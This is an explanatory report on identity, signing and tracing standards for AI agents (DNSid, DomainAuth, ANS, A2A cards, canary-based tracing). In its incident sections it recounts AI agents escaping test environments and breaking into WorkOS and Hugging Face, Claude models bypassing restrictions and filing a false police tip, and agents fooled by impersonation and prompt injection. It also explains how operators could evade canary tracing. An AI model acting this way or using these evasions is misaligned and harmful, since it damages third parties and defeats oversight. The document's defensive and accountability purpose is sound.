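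The draft's record of responsibility is also voluntary, so it can't identify the owner of an agent that carries no DNSid name. *Every Agent Needs a Name* (Wallace, 2026) describes an incident at WorkOS, a company that sells login software. On 30 October 2026 an intruder copied records in bulk from one of its internal tools. A week later WorkOS reported that the intruder was an AI security agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment. The researcher had come forward after reading the company's first notice; WorkOS hadn't traced the owner itself. Wallace presents this as the gap that DNSid and similar proposals are meant to fill, but they would have helped only if the researcher had registered the agent and the agent had shown its name during the break-in.

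The premise that accountability ends at the registrant also suits the draft's backers. Identity Digital (2026) describes its portfolio of top-level domains as the world's largest, and Domain Brief reports that the company says it operates more than 34 million domains. In September, Identity Digital spun off the DNSid team as a company called Known but remains an investor.

### DomainAuth: saving the DNS evidence with the signature

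The auditor's problem would be easier if the bank had kept proof of what DNS contained in March. *DomainAuth Version 1* (Narea, 2025), a draft that expired in October 2025, describes how a signer can supply this proof with each message. DomainAuth grew out of Letro, a messaging app for people cut off from the internet by war or censorship. Letro messages may travel for weeks on physical storage devices, so the recipient has to check a signature without contacting any server.

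Acme's agent would send its report with a signature bundle, which contains three things:

```
DNSSEC chain    the signed DNS answers from the root down to
                _domainauth.acmecorp.example, where Acme
                publishes a hash of its public key
certificates    one for Acme's key, and one in which Acme
                vouches for the agent's key
signature       covers the report, its intended use and the
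                period for which the signature is valid
```

The auditor chooses a date, 12 March, and checks each link from the root's key down to the report. The DNSSEC signatures, the certificates and the report's signature must all have been valid together for at least one second within the chosen period. No part of the bundle may be valid for more than 90 days, but the auditor can still check in October whether the bundle was valid in March. Acme can delete its old key from DNS as soon as it starts using a new one, because everyone who received a bundle already has the evidence.

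The DNSSEC chain in a DomainAuth bundle proves that the domain itself published the key, which DNSid's issuance event doesn't prove. If Acme included a DNSSEC chain in the issuance event, the auditor could tell a genuine event from one that a stranger had made up. The bundle doesn't name the agent, though. DomainAuth gives names to human users, but software signs on behalf of the whole organisation, so the auditor would learn only that some program with a certificate from acmecorp.example had signed.

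A valid bundle still doesn't prove when the report was signed. A thief who copied the agent's key in June could sign a report, date it 12 March, and bundle it with the agent's March certificate and that month's DNS answers, which are public and which anyone could have saved. The bundle would verify. DomainAuth also has no way to revoke a key, because an offline recipient couldn't check for a revocation. Narea relies on short validity periods instead.

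After selling the domain, Acme could also keep signing messages as acmecorp.example. DNSSEC signatures often expire within days or weeks, so DomainAuth lets a domain's owner have recipients accept them for up to 90 days. If Acme saved its DNSSEC chain just before the sale on 15 July, it could keep signing until about 13 October, and recipients would attribute its messages to a domain that now belonged to Birch. Narea recommends that a new owner wait 90 days before using DomainAuth. This keeps two companies from signing under the same name at once, though it doesn't invalidate Acme's signatures.

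An auditor's software must also trust the DNS root's old key to check a bundle from before the key change of October 2026. The draft explains how to add new root keys but not how to keep retired ones for checking old evidence. Few domains could produce a bundle, because DomainAuth requires DNSSEC.

### Signed credit for AI-written code

Code can stay in use for years after someone writes it, so the question of who was responsible often comes up late. Most software projects keep their code in Git, a program that stores each set of changes as a commit, with a message describing it. Morrison (2026), in *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers*, proposes adding lines to this message that separate the people, bots and AI models involved. (This version of the draft expired on 19 November 2026.) If an Acme employee used a model to correct the agent's stock count, the message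 might read:

```
Count returned units only once

Acted-By: ~alice
Executed-By: ~acme-merge.bot
Drafted-With: ~example-model-1
Identity-Signature: ed25519:...
Identity-Key-Id: did:alter:~alice#key-2027
```

Each name leads to a DNS record. A person or organisation holds a key and signs the commit. A bot holds a key with limited powers and can countersign, although the draft's verification steps check only the person's or organisation's signature. A model has no key, so it can't sign, and its DNS record only describes it. Software that reads these lines must reject a commit that names a model under Acted-By, so that only a person or an organisation can be the responsible party.

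Existing conventions don't let anyone verify this distinction. Anthropic's "Co-Authored-By: Claude" line is ordinary text that anyone can type. The Linux kernel project reserves its "Signed-off-by" line for humans, who use it to certify that they have the right to contribute the code. It asks contributors to disclose AI help under "Assisted-by". Git can already sign commits cryptographically, but each hosting platform keeps its own directory of keys.

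In Morrison's scheme, Alice signs only the tree hash, which Git computes from all the project's files as they stand after a commit. She can't sign the commit's own hash because it depends on the commit message, which has to contain her signature. Signing the tree hash also keeps the signature valid when a developer rewrites the project's history, as long as the files end up identical. Often they don't, such as when Alice's change moves to a branch where colleagues have edited other files. The tree hash then changes, and her signature no longer verifies.

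The message isn't part of the tree hash, so the signature doesn't protect the Drafted-With line. Anyone who can rewrite the commit could change the model's name or delete the line, and Alice's signature would still be valid. Morrison writes that the signature ties her to her claim about the tools she used, but it would have to cover that line to do so. The draft does acknowledge that the scheme can't detect contributors who name a model they never used or leave out one they did.

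For old commits, Morrison recommends keeping retired public keys in DNS, each with its own label. This works while the same owner keeps the domain. If Alice's key were under acmecorp.example, Birch could delete it after the sale, or publish a different key under the old label. The signature doesn't cover a date, so with that new key Birch could sign code and attribute it to Alice in a backdated commit. An optional line in the draft links a commit to an entry in a transparency log, which would give an auditor independent evidence, but Morrison leaves the log itself to a future document.

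## Agent Name Service and signed agent cards: how two agents check each other

The supplier may have an agent too. Acme's purchasing agent would then also need to verify the supplier's agent before paying a deposit or revealing how low Acme's stock was. The Agent Name Service (ANS) gives both agents names under their companies' domains and lets each check the other when they connect. It began with a research paper, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), and GoDaddy, which sells domain names, supplied the first code.

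### Finding the supplier's agent

Acme's agent first has to find the supplier's agent. *DNS for AI Discovery* (Mozley, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes three starting points. Acme's agent may know both the supplier and its ordering agent, only the supplier, or only that it needs someone who sells X-42. Each search takes more time and computation than the one before.

DNS-AID puts an agent's address and other details in DNS under a predictable name, such as `_orders._a2a._agents.supplier.example`. It uses existing record types, so it works on many DNS servers that companies already run, according to Help Net Security's *DNS-AID lets AI agents find and verify each other through DNS*.

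An agent that searches by product alone takes the greatest risk. It has no name from before the search to compare with the one it finds, and anyone can advertise a product such as X-42.

### Registering the two agents

Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, an individual Internet-Draft from April, give each agent a name made up of a version number and a domain:

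```
ans://v1.4.0.purchasing.acmecorp.example
ans://v2.1.0.orders.supplier.example
```

The supplier would register its agent as follows:

1. Its software creates the agent's keys and keeps the private ones. It sends a registration authority the domain, the version, at least one web address where the agent takes requests, and an application for a certificate.
2. The registration authority checks that the supplier controls the domain, using the same kind of token test as Let's Encrypt.
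3. A public certificate authority issues an ordinary server certificate for orders.supplier.example, unless the supplier already has one. A private certificate authority issues an identity certificate that contains the full ANS name.
4. The registration authority signs a record of the registration and submits it to a transparency log. Nobody can withdraw the record after this step.
5. The supplier receives the certificates and the text of some DNS records to publish.

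Agents need two certificates because the rules for publicly trusted server certificates don't allow names in the ans:// format. Acme's software therefore also needs the private authority's root certificate, which browsers and operating systems don't include.

One of the DNS records leads to the agent's entry in the log:

```
_ans-badge.orders.supplier.example. IN TXT
  "v=ans-badge1; version=v2.1.0;
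   url=https://log.example.net/v1/agents/550e..."
```

The April draft was due to expire on 15 October, and the project now publishes its specification on its own website. Rudra (2026), in *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, reports that the main DNS records now use DNS-AID's format and that ANS adds one record pointing to the log.

Registration establishes control of a domain, as a web certificate does. An operator can add its Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies a registered company. When a platform registers an agent for a customer, the entry could name the platform as the provider and use the code to identify the customer. However, the project has postponed this feature, according to Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), a machine-written news summary.

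The name also doesn't distinguish between running copies of an agent. If Acme runs fifty copies of version 1.4.0 under one domain, they all have the same ANS name. Flanagan reports that IETF participants discussed in November this distinction between software and a running instance of it. She also asks what a service needs to know about a subagent that another agent has created to do part of a task.

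### The connection between the agents

On an ordinary HTTPS connection, only the server proves its identity. ANS uses mutual TLS, in which both sides do:

1. Acme's agent connects to orders.supplier.example.
2. The supplier's agent presents its server certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. It also asks for a certificate in return.
3. Acme's agent checks the certificate and the proof, as a browser would.
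4. Acme's agent presents its identity certificate and proves that it holds that private key.
5. The supplier's agent checks both against the private authority's root certificate, and reads the name ans://v1.4.0.purchasing.acmecorp.example.
6. Acme's agent follows the DNS record to the log and compares the hash of the supplier's server certificate with the one recorded at registration.

Each agent proves it holds its private key by signing data that includes random values chosen for that connection, so an eavesdropper can't record the signature and reuse it later.

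In the April draft's steps, only the agent that opens the connection consults the log. Le Fil IA describes a fuller check in the current specification. Before trusting another agent, an agent confirms that the log contains the other agent's certificate, that the registration is valid and unrevoked, and that the other agent holds the private key. It can check for the key through mutual TLS or through DPoP, where the sender attaches a short signed token to each request. DPoP is useful when a proxy handles the TLS connection and the agent behind it never sees the other agent's certificate.

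Courtney and colleagues define three levels of checking. Bronze is the ordinary certificate check. Silver also compares the certificate with a hash in DNS, protected by DNSSEC, and Gold adds a check against the log. If the log doesn't respond, Acme's agent falls back to Silver and records the downgrade. If the supplier's domain also lacks DNSSEC, as most domains do, the agent falls back to Bronze. In that case, an attacker who had tricked a certificate authority into issuing a certificate for the supplier's domain could block the log and would then have to pass only the Bronze check, which the certificate would satisfy. Acme could prevent this by refusing to pay anyone it had not checked at Gold level.

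Revocation also takes time to reach everyone. The April draft sets a five-minute target for updating the certificate status lists. Agents can check each other offline, using a signed receipt from the log and a short-lived status token, but Le Fil IA reports that a revocation can then take up to 2 hours and 10 minutes to reach them. A thief with the supplier's key could accept deposits during that time.

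Mutual TLS lets the two agents verify each other's identity while they are connected, but it leaves neither company with a signed order, so the supplier couldn't use it to prove to a court what Acme ordered. To provide that proof, Acme's agent would also have to sign the request, as it does under Groundmark.

### Changed software and false registrations

Courtney and colleagues require a new version number and a new registration for every change to an agent's software. This rule is meant to catch a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly replaces its model. But the registration authority doesn't inspect the running code, so a supplier that changes the model without registering a new version will still pass every check. The draft leaves it to future work to prove what software is running.

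GoDaddy publicly claims more than this for ANS. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, GoDaddy executive Sine (2026) writes that businesses can verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version. Sine gives the example of a supplier that buys a procurement agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. ANS monitors would check the domain's registration data for a new owner. If the supplier bought the whole company that ran the agent, the registered owner might not change, and nothing would alert the agent's customers.

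An old version may also stay valid after a new one replaces it. GoDaddy's *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* describes automatic revocation after 24 to 72 hours. The April draft sets no deadline, so an operator could leave a version with a known flaw registered for months.

A dishonest or hacked registration authority could do more damage. It could obtain an identity certificate for purchasing.acmecorp.example and give it to a fraudster, who could then connect to the supplier as Acme without touching Acme's DNS. If the supplier required a log entry, the registration authority would have to record the false registration publicly, and Acme could discover it by watching the log for its own domain. One organisation may run both the registration authority and the log. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards fail if the operators of the two collude. They propose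 publishing the log's root hashes on an independent ledger, which would expose later changes to the log but wouldn't stop anyone from adding a false entry.

### Signed agent cards

Once connected, the agents need a common way to exchange requests. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, provides one. Each agent that accepts work publishes an agent card, a file that describes what it does and how to reach it. The supplier's card, in shortened form, might be:

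```
{
  "name": "Supplier Ordering Agent",
  "provider": {"organization": "Supplier Ltd",
               "url": "https://supplier.example"},
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"url": "https://orders.supplier.example/a2a", ...}],
  "skills": [{"id": "place-order", ...}],
  "signatures": [{"protected": "eyJhbG...", "signature": "QFdk..."}]
}
```

The card is normally on the agent's own web server, under /.well-known/, and HTTPS protects it on the way to Acme. A2A makes signing optional, but a signature is more useful when Acme gets the card from a directory or a cache. To sign the card, the supplier leaves out the signatures field, puts the rest into a standard layout, and signs it together with a header that names the algorithm and the key. If the directory's owner changed the web address in the card to divert orders, the signature check would fail.

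Acme's agent has to know whose key to use. The signed header may include the address of a key file, but a forger could edit the card, sign it again and point to their own file. Acme's agent must therefore also check that the key belongs to supplier.example. Even then, the company name may be false, because the operator can type any name in the organization field.

### A copied card

Because the card is public, a fraudster can also copy it unchanged, including the signature. Suppose the fraudster's agent contacts Acme's agent, offers a discount on X-42 and attaches the supplier's genuine card. The signature verifies because the supplier did sign the card, but it doesn't show that the supplier sent this message.

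Acme's agent could end the conversation and connect to the address in the card, which leads to the real supplier. If it wants to continue, it needs a live proof that the other agent holds the supplier's private key:

1. Acme's agent generates a random value that it has never used before and sends it to the other agent.
2. The other agent signs this value, Acme's domain and the time with its private key.
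3. Acme's agent verifies the signature with the key it has already linked to supplier.example.

The fraudster has the card but not the key, so the second step fails. Including Acme's domain prevents the fraudster from sending Acme's random value to the real supplier under their own name and passing back the signed reply. (If the fraudster relayed the entire conversation, Acme's agent would also need to link the proof to the TLS connection.)

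Mutual TLS includes a proof of this kind. *Agent Identity and Discovery (AID)* (Nemethi, 2026), a September Internet-Draft, describes how to publish an agent's address in a TXT record and adds such a proof based on signed HTTP messages.

### A lookalike supplier

Now suppose the fraudster doesn't try to steal the supplier's name. They register the domain supplier-parts.example, sign it with DNSSEC and set up an agent there. They then email Acme: "Our ordering agent has moved to orders.supplier-parts.example. Please pay deposits there from Monday." Acme's purchasing agent reads the email, accepts the new name and begins its checks:

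| Check | Result | What Acme's agent has learned |
|---|---|---|
| Server certificate | Pass | The server belongs to supplier-parts.example |
| Certificate hash in DNS | Pass | The domain's owner published this certificate |
| Log entry | Pass | Someone who controlled the domain registered this agent |
| Revocation | Pass | Nobody has revoked the registration |
| Agent card | Pass | The holder of the domain's key signed the card |
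| Live proof | Pass | The other agent has the private key |

Every check gives a correct result. The connection is secure, and the agent at the other end really is orders.supplier-parts.example. Acme's agent still pays the deposit to the fraudster because, before the first check, it took the supplier's domain from an email that the supplier hadn't sent.

Courtney and colleagues open their draft with a similar case, in which a payment agent must decide whether to send $50,000 to an invoicing agent on a lookalike domain. They mainly propose using additional evidence, such as company identifiers, audits and past transactions, which separate services would combine into a score. As with DNSid, relying on history would disadvantage honest newcomers.

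Certificates that include a company's legal name are of limited help because different companies can have the same name. In 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll set up a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained a certificate in that name, although a well-known payments company was already called Stripe. Both companies were real, and the certificate authority had followed its rules.

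Acme can avoid the problem by taking the supplier's domain from a contract or an invoice it has paid. If a message announces a new domain, an employee can call the supplier at a number already on file. The real supplier can also search the ANS log for names that resemble its own, but this protects Acme only if the supplier notices the fraud before Acme pays.

### How language-model agents judge identity

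The language model inside Acme's agent might believe the email even if its instructions tell it to be careful. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested how agents handle this kind of deception. They gave language-model agents email accounts, file storage, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands. Over two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes trying to make them misbehave.

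One researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. In a channel where the agent had already dealt with the owner, it noticed that the user ID was different and refused to obey. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, and the agent accepted the display name as proof of identity. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted files that held its memory and settings, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access.

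A Discord account has the same user ID in every channel, so comparing IDs would have exposed the impostor both times. The agent compared them the first time but not the second, when it mattered more. The study reports individual cases and doesn't measure how often agents make this mistake.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on false claims. The researchers built a simulated market in which customers' agents chose and paid businesses' agents, and had some businesses use manipulative text, including made-up credentials. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every tactic. When the customers' agents ran on GPT-OSS-20b or Qwen3-4b, two small open models, appeals to false authority or popularity increased payments to the dishonest businesses. When the businesses inserted commands aimed at the customer's agent, those two models and GPT-4o sent all payments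 to those businesses.

An agent card can also contain text that misleads the model reading it. In *Agent in the Middle*, Neaves (2025) of the security company Trustwave gave a rogue agent an A2A card that exaggerated the agent's abilities. The model that assigned the work read the cards and chose the rogue agent.

Newer models may be harder to fool. None of these experiments gave the agents a certificate or signature to verify, so they don't show whether a model would use such a check reliably.

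### Checking identity outside the model

Acme doesn't need to leave the check to the model. Ordinary code can perform it before the model sees a message:

```
domain  = name in the verified certificate
company = approved_suppliers[domain]
if company is missing, or the log shows a revocation:
    stop and ask an employee
pass the message to the model, labelled with the company's name
```

The code compares exact names, so it finds no match for supplier-parts.example on the list, however convincing the email is. A few lines of code comparing the user ID in every channel would have protected the Discord agent in the same way.

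The model must not be able to change the list or bypass the code. If it can add suppliers, a fraudster can get onto the list by sending it a persuasive email. If it can reach the payment system directly, it can pay someone who never passed the check. Bank details should also come from Acme's records, because a criminal who breaks into the genuine supplier's agent could send new ones over a verified connection.

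This makes Acme's agent less independent, since an employee has to approve each new supplier. That seems acceptable for a company that adds a few suppliers a month. It would be less practical for a shopping agent that compares hundreds of unfamiliar stores, though that agent could browse freely and ask for approval only before paying. Operators will have to build such controls themselves, because ANS doesn't determine what an agent does with the result of a check.

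### Permission to place the order

Even after both agents have passed every check, the supplier doesn't know whether Acme's agent may spend $50,000. The Agent Name Service (ANS) home page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, explains that ANS establishes identity and that applications still decide what another agent may do. Some publicity has blurred this distinction. Sine writes that ANS would let agents confirm what others "are authorized to do", and Riley (2026) describes it in much the same way in *Linux Foundation extends DNS to AI agents with new Agent Name Service*.

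Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, handles permission separately, using signed statements called mandates. A buyer who is present signs the final contents of the cart. If the agent will buy something later on its own, the buyer signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a price limit.

Acme's purchasing manager might sign a mandate on Monday for up to ten units of X-42, at no more than $500 each, by Friday. On Wednesday the supplier's agent offers three units at $450 and signs the offer. The supplier's software can compare the offer with the mandate and accept the order. If hidden text on a web page led Acme's agent to order three thousand units, all the identity checks would still pass, but the order would exceed the mandate.

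A mandate doesn't show whether Acme needs the parts, and the supplier still has to know that this manager may buy on Acme's behalf. The mandate can also reveal too much, since a supplier that sees the $500 limit has little reason to offer $450. Flanagan notes that a service can sometimes confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

### Competing standards and their backers

On 10 November 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) took on ANS as one of its projects, with support from eleven organisations, including GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Cisco, Salesforce and the certificate authority DigiCert. AGNTCY, another Linux Foundation project, can already check ANS identities in its directory of agents.

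GoDaddy still has considerable influence. Rudra reports that GoDaddy employees hold three of the five seats on the first steering committee. The project must hold an election within twelve months, after which no company may have half the seats or more.

The technology is also unfinished. The Linux Foundation calls the specification formalised, but the project describes its documents on its website as drafts under active development. Wallace notes that a Cloud Security Alliance review in June found mock cryptography in the reference software. The project now offers software that developers can run themselves, including a registration authority, a log and an offline verifier.

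Verisign, which operates the .com registry, has proposed a different way to find agents. Domain Brief reports that the company's June Internet-Draft defines two new DNS record types. An AIDISCA record would contain an agent's address, protocol, capabilities and information for checking its certificate. An AIINDEX record would list the domain names that have such records. Verisign's researchers argue in CircleID's *Proposed New DNS Resource Record Types for AI Agent Discovery* that DNS already works at the necessary scale and that DNSSEC can protect the answers. Dedicated types would let software request agent records directly, but DNS hosting companies would have to support them first. DNS-AID avoids this delay by using existing types.

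The IETF hasn't chosen between these approaches. Its July session on agent discovery, called DAWN, was meant to find out whether enough people would work on the subject and could agree on its scope. Participants began debating a draft charter in August.

Domain companies have an interest in ANS, though it might not lead to many domain sales. Acme could register a hundred agents under acmecorp.example without buying another domain. But each new software version needs a registration and an identity certificate, so the companies that provide those services may gain more than those that sell domains. Open Source Watch points out that AI platforms with their own agent directories could lose some control over their customers. Courtney and colleagues leave the fees and the rules for settling name disputes to a future paper.

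## Tracing agents that do not sign: the Hugging Face intrusion

A signature identifies an agent only if its operator has set up a key and the agent uses it. In July 2026, AI agents that did not identify themselves broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The two companies took a week after the attack ended to trace the agents to OpenAI.

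### What each company could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company used to reconstruct the attack's timeline and list the credentials the attacker had touched. The company concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the whole attack, but it didn't know which model powered the agents or whether a commercial provider hosted that model. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

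The usual clues, account names and network connections, pointed to the wrong people. The agents had used access credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, so the account names belonged to those users. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents also relayed traffic through an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, so an investigator who traced those connections would have found that customer.

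On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool raised an alert about OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but still saw no link to Hugging Face.

They found the link on 20 July, partly by luck. OpenAI's staff discovered some Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in a third party's account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack, and said its own investigation had found the same third-party account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI said it was responsible the next day, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes.

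The server name was weak evidence by itself, since an attacker can plant another company's name. The credentials were stronger evidence, because the same long random strings are unlikely to appear in two unrelated investigations in one week.

Mandatory request signing would probably not have identified OpenAI sooner. OpenAI had no reason to give a signing key to agents that were never meant to reach the internet. Even if a gateway at the edge of its network had signed all outgoing traffic, the signatures on relayed traffic would have reached only the relay, which then sent its own requests. Hugging Face could have refused all unsigned requests, but that would have locked out many ordinary users' programs, and the agents could have created a key under a new domain.

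Some of the requests might have been blocked if each user's credential had worked only together with that user's private key, because a credential found online would have been useless by itself. Hugging Face would then have had less damage to investigate, but it still wouldn't have known who was trying to get in.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Signing would have been more useful in a case Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and bypassing restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified those agencies and called the real-world impact minimal.

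On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site with a form for tips about unsolved murders. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

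The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

In this case, the operator was honest and controlled the software that sent the form. That software could have signed the request with Anthropic's key, regardless of what the model typed. If the police website had checked signatures, it could have rejected the tip immediately, and someone could have alerted Anthropic in July. But the website couldn't have refused all unsigned tips, because the form is meant for people, whose browsers don't sign requests.

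The other websites could also have used a signature to identify the operator of the misbehaving agent. But Anthropic's signature would have covered only requests its software sent directly, not any requests a model sent from a server it had taken over.

### Planting a string for the provider to find

Hugging Face and OpenAI connected their investigations through strings that both held. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose creating such strings on purpose. The victim of an unsigned agent sees what the agent does, while the model provider sees the agent's calls to the model and the account that pays for them. A distinctive piece of text, which they call a canary, can connect the two when it passes from one to the other.

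Suppose an unknown agent keeps placing orders for X-42 in the supplier's web chat, each time under a different company's name, and never pays. The supplier reports this to an authority that model providers recognise, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. They proceed as follows:

1. The authority works out what the agent reads. Here it reads the supplier's replies.
2. It makes up a random code, and the supplier puts it in the next reply: "Your quote number is SQ-8F3K-2217."
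3. The agent passes the reply to its language model, so the code enters the provider's log along with the time, the session and the account.
4. The authority notes that the agent received the reply at 9:15. It sends the code and a time window, such as 9:13 to 9:17, to every participating provider.
5. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window. One of them finds the code, and with it the account.
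6. That provider reviews the match. It can warn the customer, suspend the account, or disclose the customer's identity if the law requires it.

The agent's operator doesn't have to cooperate, or even know about the search.

The time window saves a lot of work. Anthropic had no such window earlier in 2026, when it searched its records to find out whether Claude had entered outside companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a batch that contained a fourth. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. A provider with an exact code and a four-minute window needs only a text search of the sessions running at that time.

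Some agents can't be contacted directly, so the authority has to predict where they will go next. If an agent is working through a company's servers in order, the authority can leave a marked file on the next one and record when something reads it. If the guess is wrong, the provider finds nothing, but the mistake doesn't incriminate anyone. A fixed code on a public web page would be riskier because other people's AI assistants may read the same page, so the website should generate a new code for each visitor.

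Planting a string may not be necessary, because Chocron and colleagues accept any long string that the agent read and that is unique within the time window. Hugging Face could have submitted file names or credentials from its own log if such a system had existed and OpenAI had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts.

### Properties of meaning and the m-of-k rule

Exact codes are easily corrupted or lost. A voice agent can mishear one, and an agent that summarises old messages to save space can drop it. An operator who wants to avoid detection can remove the code by having another program paraphrase everything before the provider's model sees it.

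For such operators, Chocron and colleagues use properties of the content's meaning or style, such as a customer's mood, the topic of a conversation or the layout of a web page. A paraphrase changes the words but usually preserves these properties. The provider detects each property with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise it.

A single property, such as anger, identifies nobody, since many customers are angry at any given moment. The authority therefore writes a list of *n* properties, picks *k* of them at random and keeps the choice secret from the operator. The provider reports any session in which it finds at least *m* of the *k* properties.

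Suppose the authority picks five properties from a list of 30. The supplier's messages will complain about a late delivery, ask numbered questions, mention a relative, apologise repeatedly and compare prices with last year's. The provider needs to find three:

| Session | Chosen properties found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Late delivery, numbered questions, apologies, price comparison | 4 of 5: match |
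| B | Late delivery, apologies | 2 of 5: no match |
| C | Relative (plus four properties from the list that the authority didn't choose) | 1 of 5: no match |

If each property occurs by chance in one session out of ten, independently of the others, about 0.9% of unrelated sessions will have at least three of the five. With 1,000 sessions in the window, that makes about nine false matches. Requiring four cuts this to about one false match in every two searches. But if the classifier recognises each planted property 90% of the time, requiring four also lowers the provider's chance of finding the right session from 99% to 92%.

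### Tests on three kinds of agent

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on conversations, web pages and hacking agents. For conversations, they generated 200,000 twelve-turn chats and had a language model rewrite some of the user's messages to include properties from a list of 30. For web agents, which collect pages, they marked copies of real pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The hacking agent ran on Qwen 3.5-9B, a small open model, and tried to solve fifteen security puzzles whose pages contained the marks.

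When nobody tried to remove the exact codes, the search recovered every one planted in a conversation or in a puzzle server's responses. On web pages, recovery depended on where the code was and how the agent processed the page. When a language model extracted the content first, codes in each of the eight best of 30 visible placements survived more than 60% of the time.

Properties of meaning gave less certain results. With five planted properties, the figures were:

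| | Conversations | Web pages | Hacking sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties needed for a match | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Marked sessions found | 96.4% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Found after general rephrasing | 83.1% | 96.2% | 92.9% |
| Found after targeted rewriting | 19.2% | 93.9% | 71.4% |
| False matches among unmarked sessions | 1.5% | 10.6% | 3.6% |

False matches are a serious problem at the scale of a large provider. If 100,000 conversations were active in the window, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce 1,500 false matches. A stricter rule that required six of nine planted properties had a rate of 0.20%, which would still produce 200. It also found only 79% of the marked conversations. The method shortens the list of suspects, but a person still has to examine those that remain.

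The authority could repeat the search with newly chosen properties. If errors were independent, three searches at the table's rates would leave less than one innocent conversation on average, and the right one would appear in all three about 90% of the time. But the errors are probably related, since a customer who writes in a certain style will do so every time. If the provider compared accounts instead of individual conversations, a company that runs thousands of sessions at once would also match by chance in almost every search.

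The results for web pages and hacking may also be too favourable. The marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text in which to find properties, and the researchers did not compare examples of equal length. The false-match rate for hacking was estimated from only 150 sessions.

### The cost of evasion

The targeted rewriting in the table assumes the operator knows the full list of properties but not which ones the authority chose. The operator's software therefore replaces every listed property it finds. This worked well on conversations, where a property may appear in only one message, but did little on web pages, where a page's purpose is evident from the headings, menus and body text.

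Rewriting also damages what the agent reads. In a test with nine planted properties, it reduced detection in conversations from 100% to 84.7%, but the messages more than doubled in length and lost 28% of their names and 27% of their numbers. A scammer's agent that loses a quarter of the numbers may ask for the wrong amount. With six planted properties, the hacking agent solved 39% of its puzzles before rewriting and 17% after. The researchers didn't measure this damage at the settings in the table, so it is unclear how much an operator would have to accept to cut detection in conversations to 19%.

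An operator who also knows *k* and *m* can defeat the search completely by refusing to process any session that has at least *m* properties from the whole list. But the operator doesn't know which properties matter, so the software must also discard sessions like C in the example, which the provider would ignore. At strict settings, it discarded 84% of unmarked conversations, 46% of unmarked web pages and 43% of unmarked hacking sessions. Losing most of its conversations would ruin a romance scam that depends on long exchanges with each victim. An operator who is collecting web pages might accept losing about half of them, because pages are easy to fetch.

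The operator also has to do the rewriting on a private machine. If the rewriting program used a commercial provider's model, the original text would appear in that provider's log.

### Self-hosted models, missing logs and privacy

The method fails if the operator runs the language model on its own computers, because then no provider has a log. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case and argue that most capable agents, including criminals', use hosted models. That may become less true as open models improve. Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open model it ran on its own machines, after commercial models refused to process the attack data. An attacker with enough hardware could run such a model too.

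Every relevant provider also has to take part. The authority usually doesn't know which model an agent uses, so abusive customers can avoid being traced by using a single provider that refuses to search. If the agent's operator buys access through a reseller, the provider finds only the reseller's account, and the authority has to ask the reseller for its records.

Providers keep logs for a limited time, so somebody must notice the harm before the logs are deleted. A provider that stores no prompts has nothing to search. The Philadelphia police could not have asked for a search, because they didn't know that the tip existed or that a model had written it.

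The search affects people who have done nothing wrong. Chocron and colleagues keep it inside the provider, so the authority doesn't see unrelated conversations, and they require providers to authenticate, limit and record all requests. These safeguards are adequate when the search is for a random code, which reveals only who received it, but searches for properties of meaning are easier to abuse. A government could submit a list that describes people planning a protest and present it as a search for a harmful agent. The provider would have to recognise the pretext and refuse, which would be difficult for a company subject to that government's laws.

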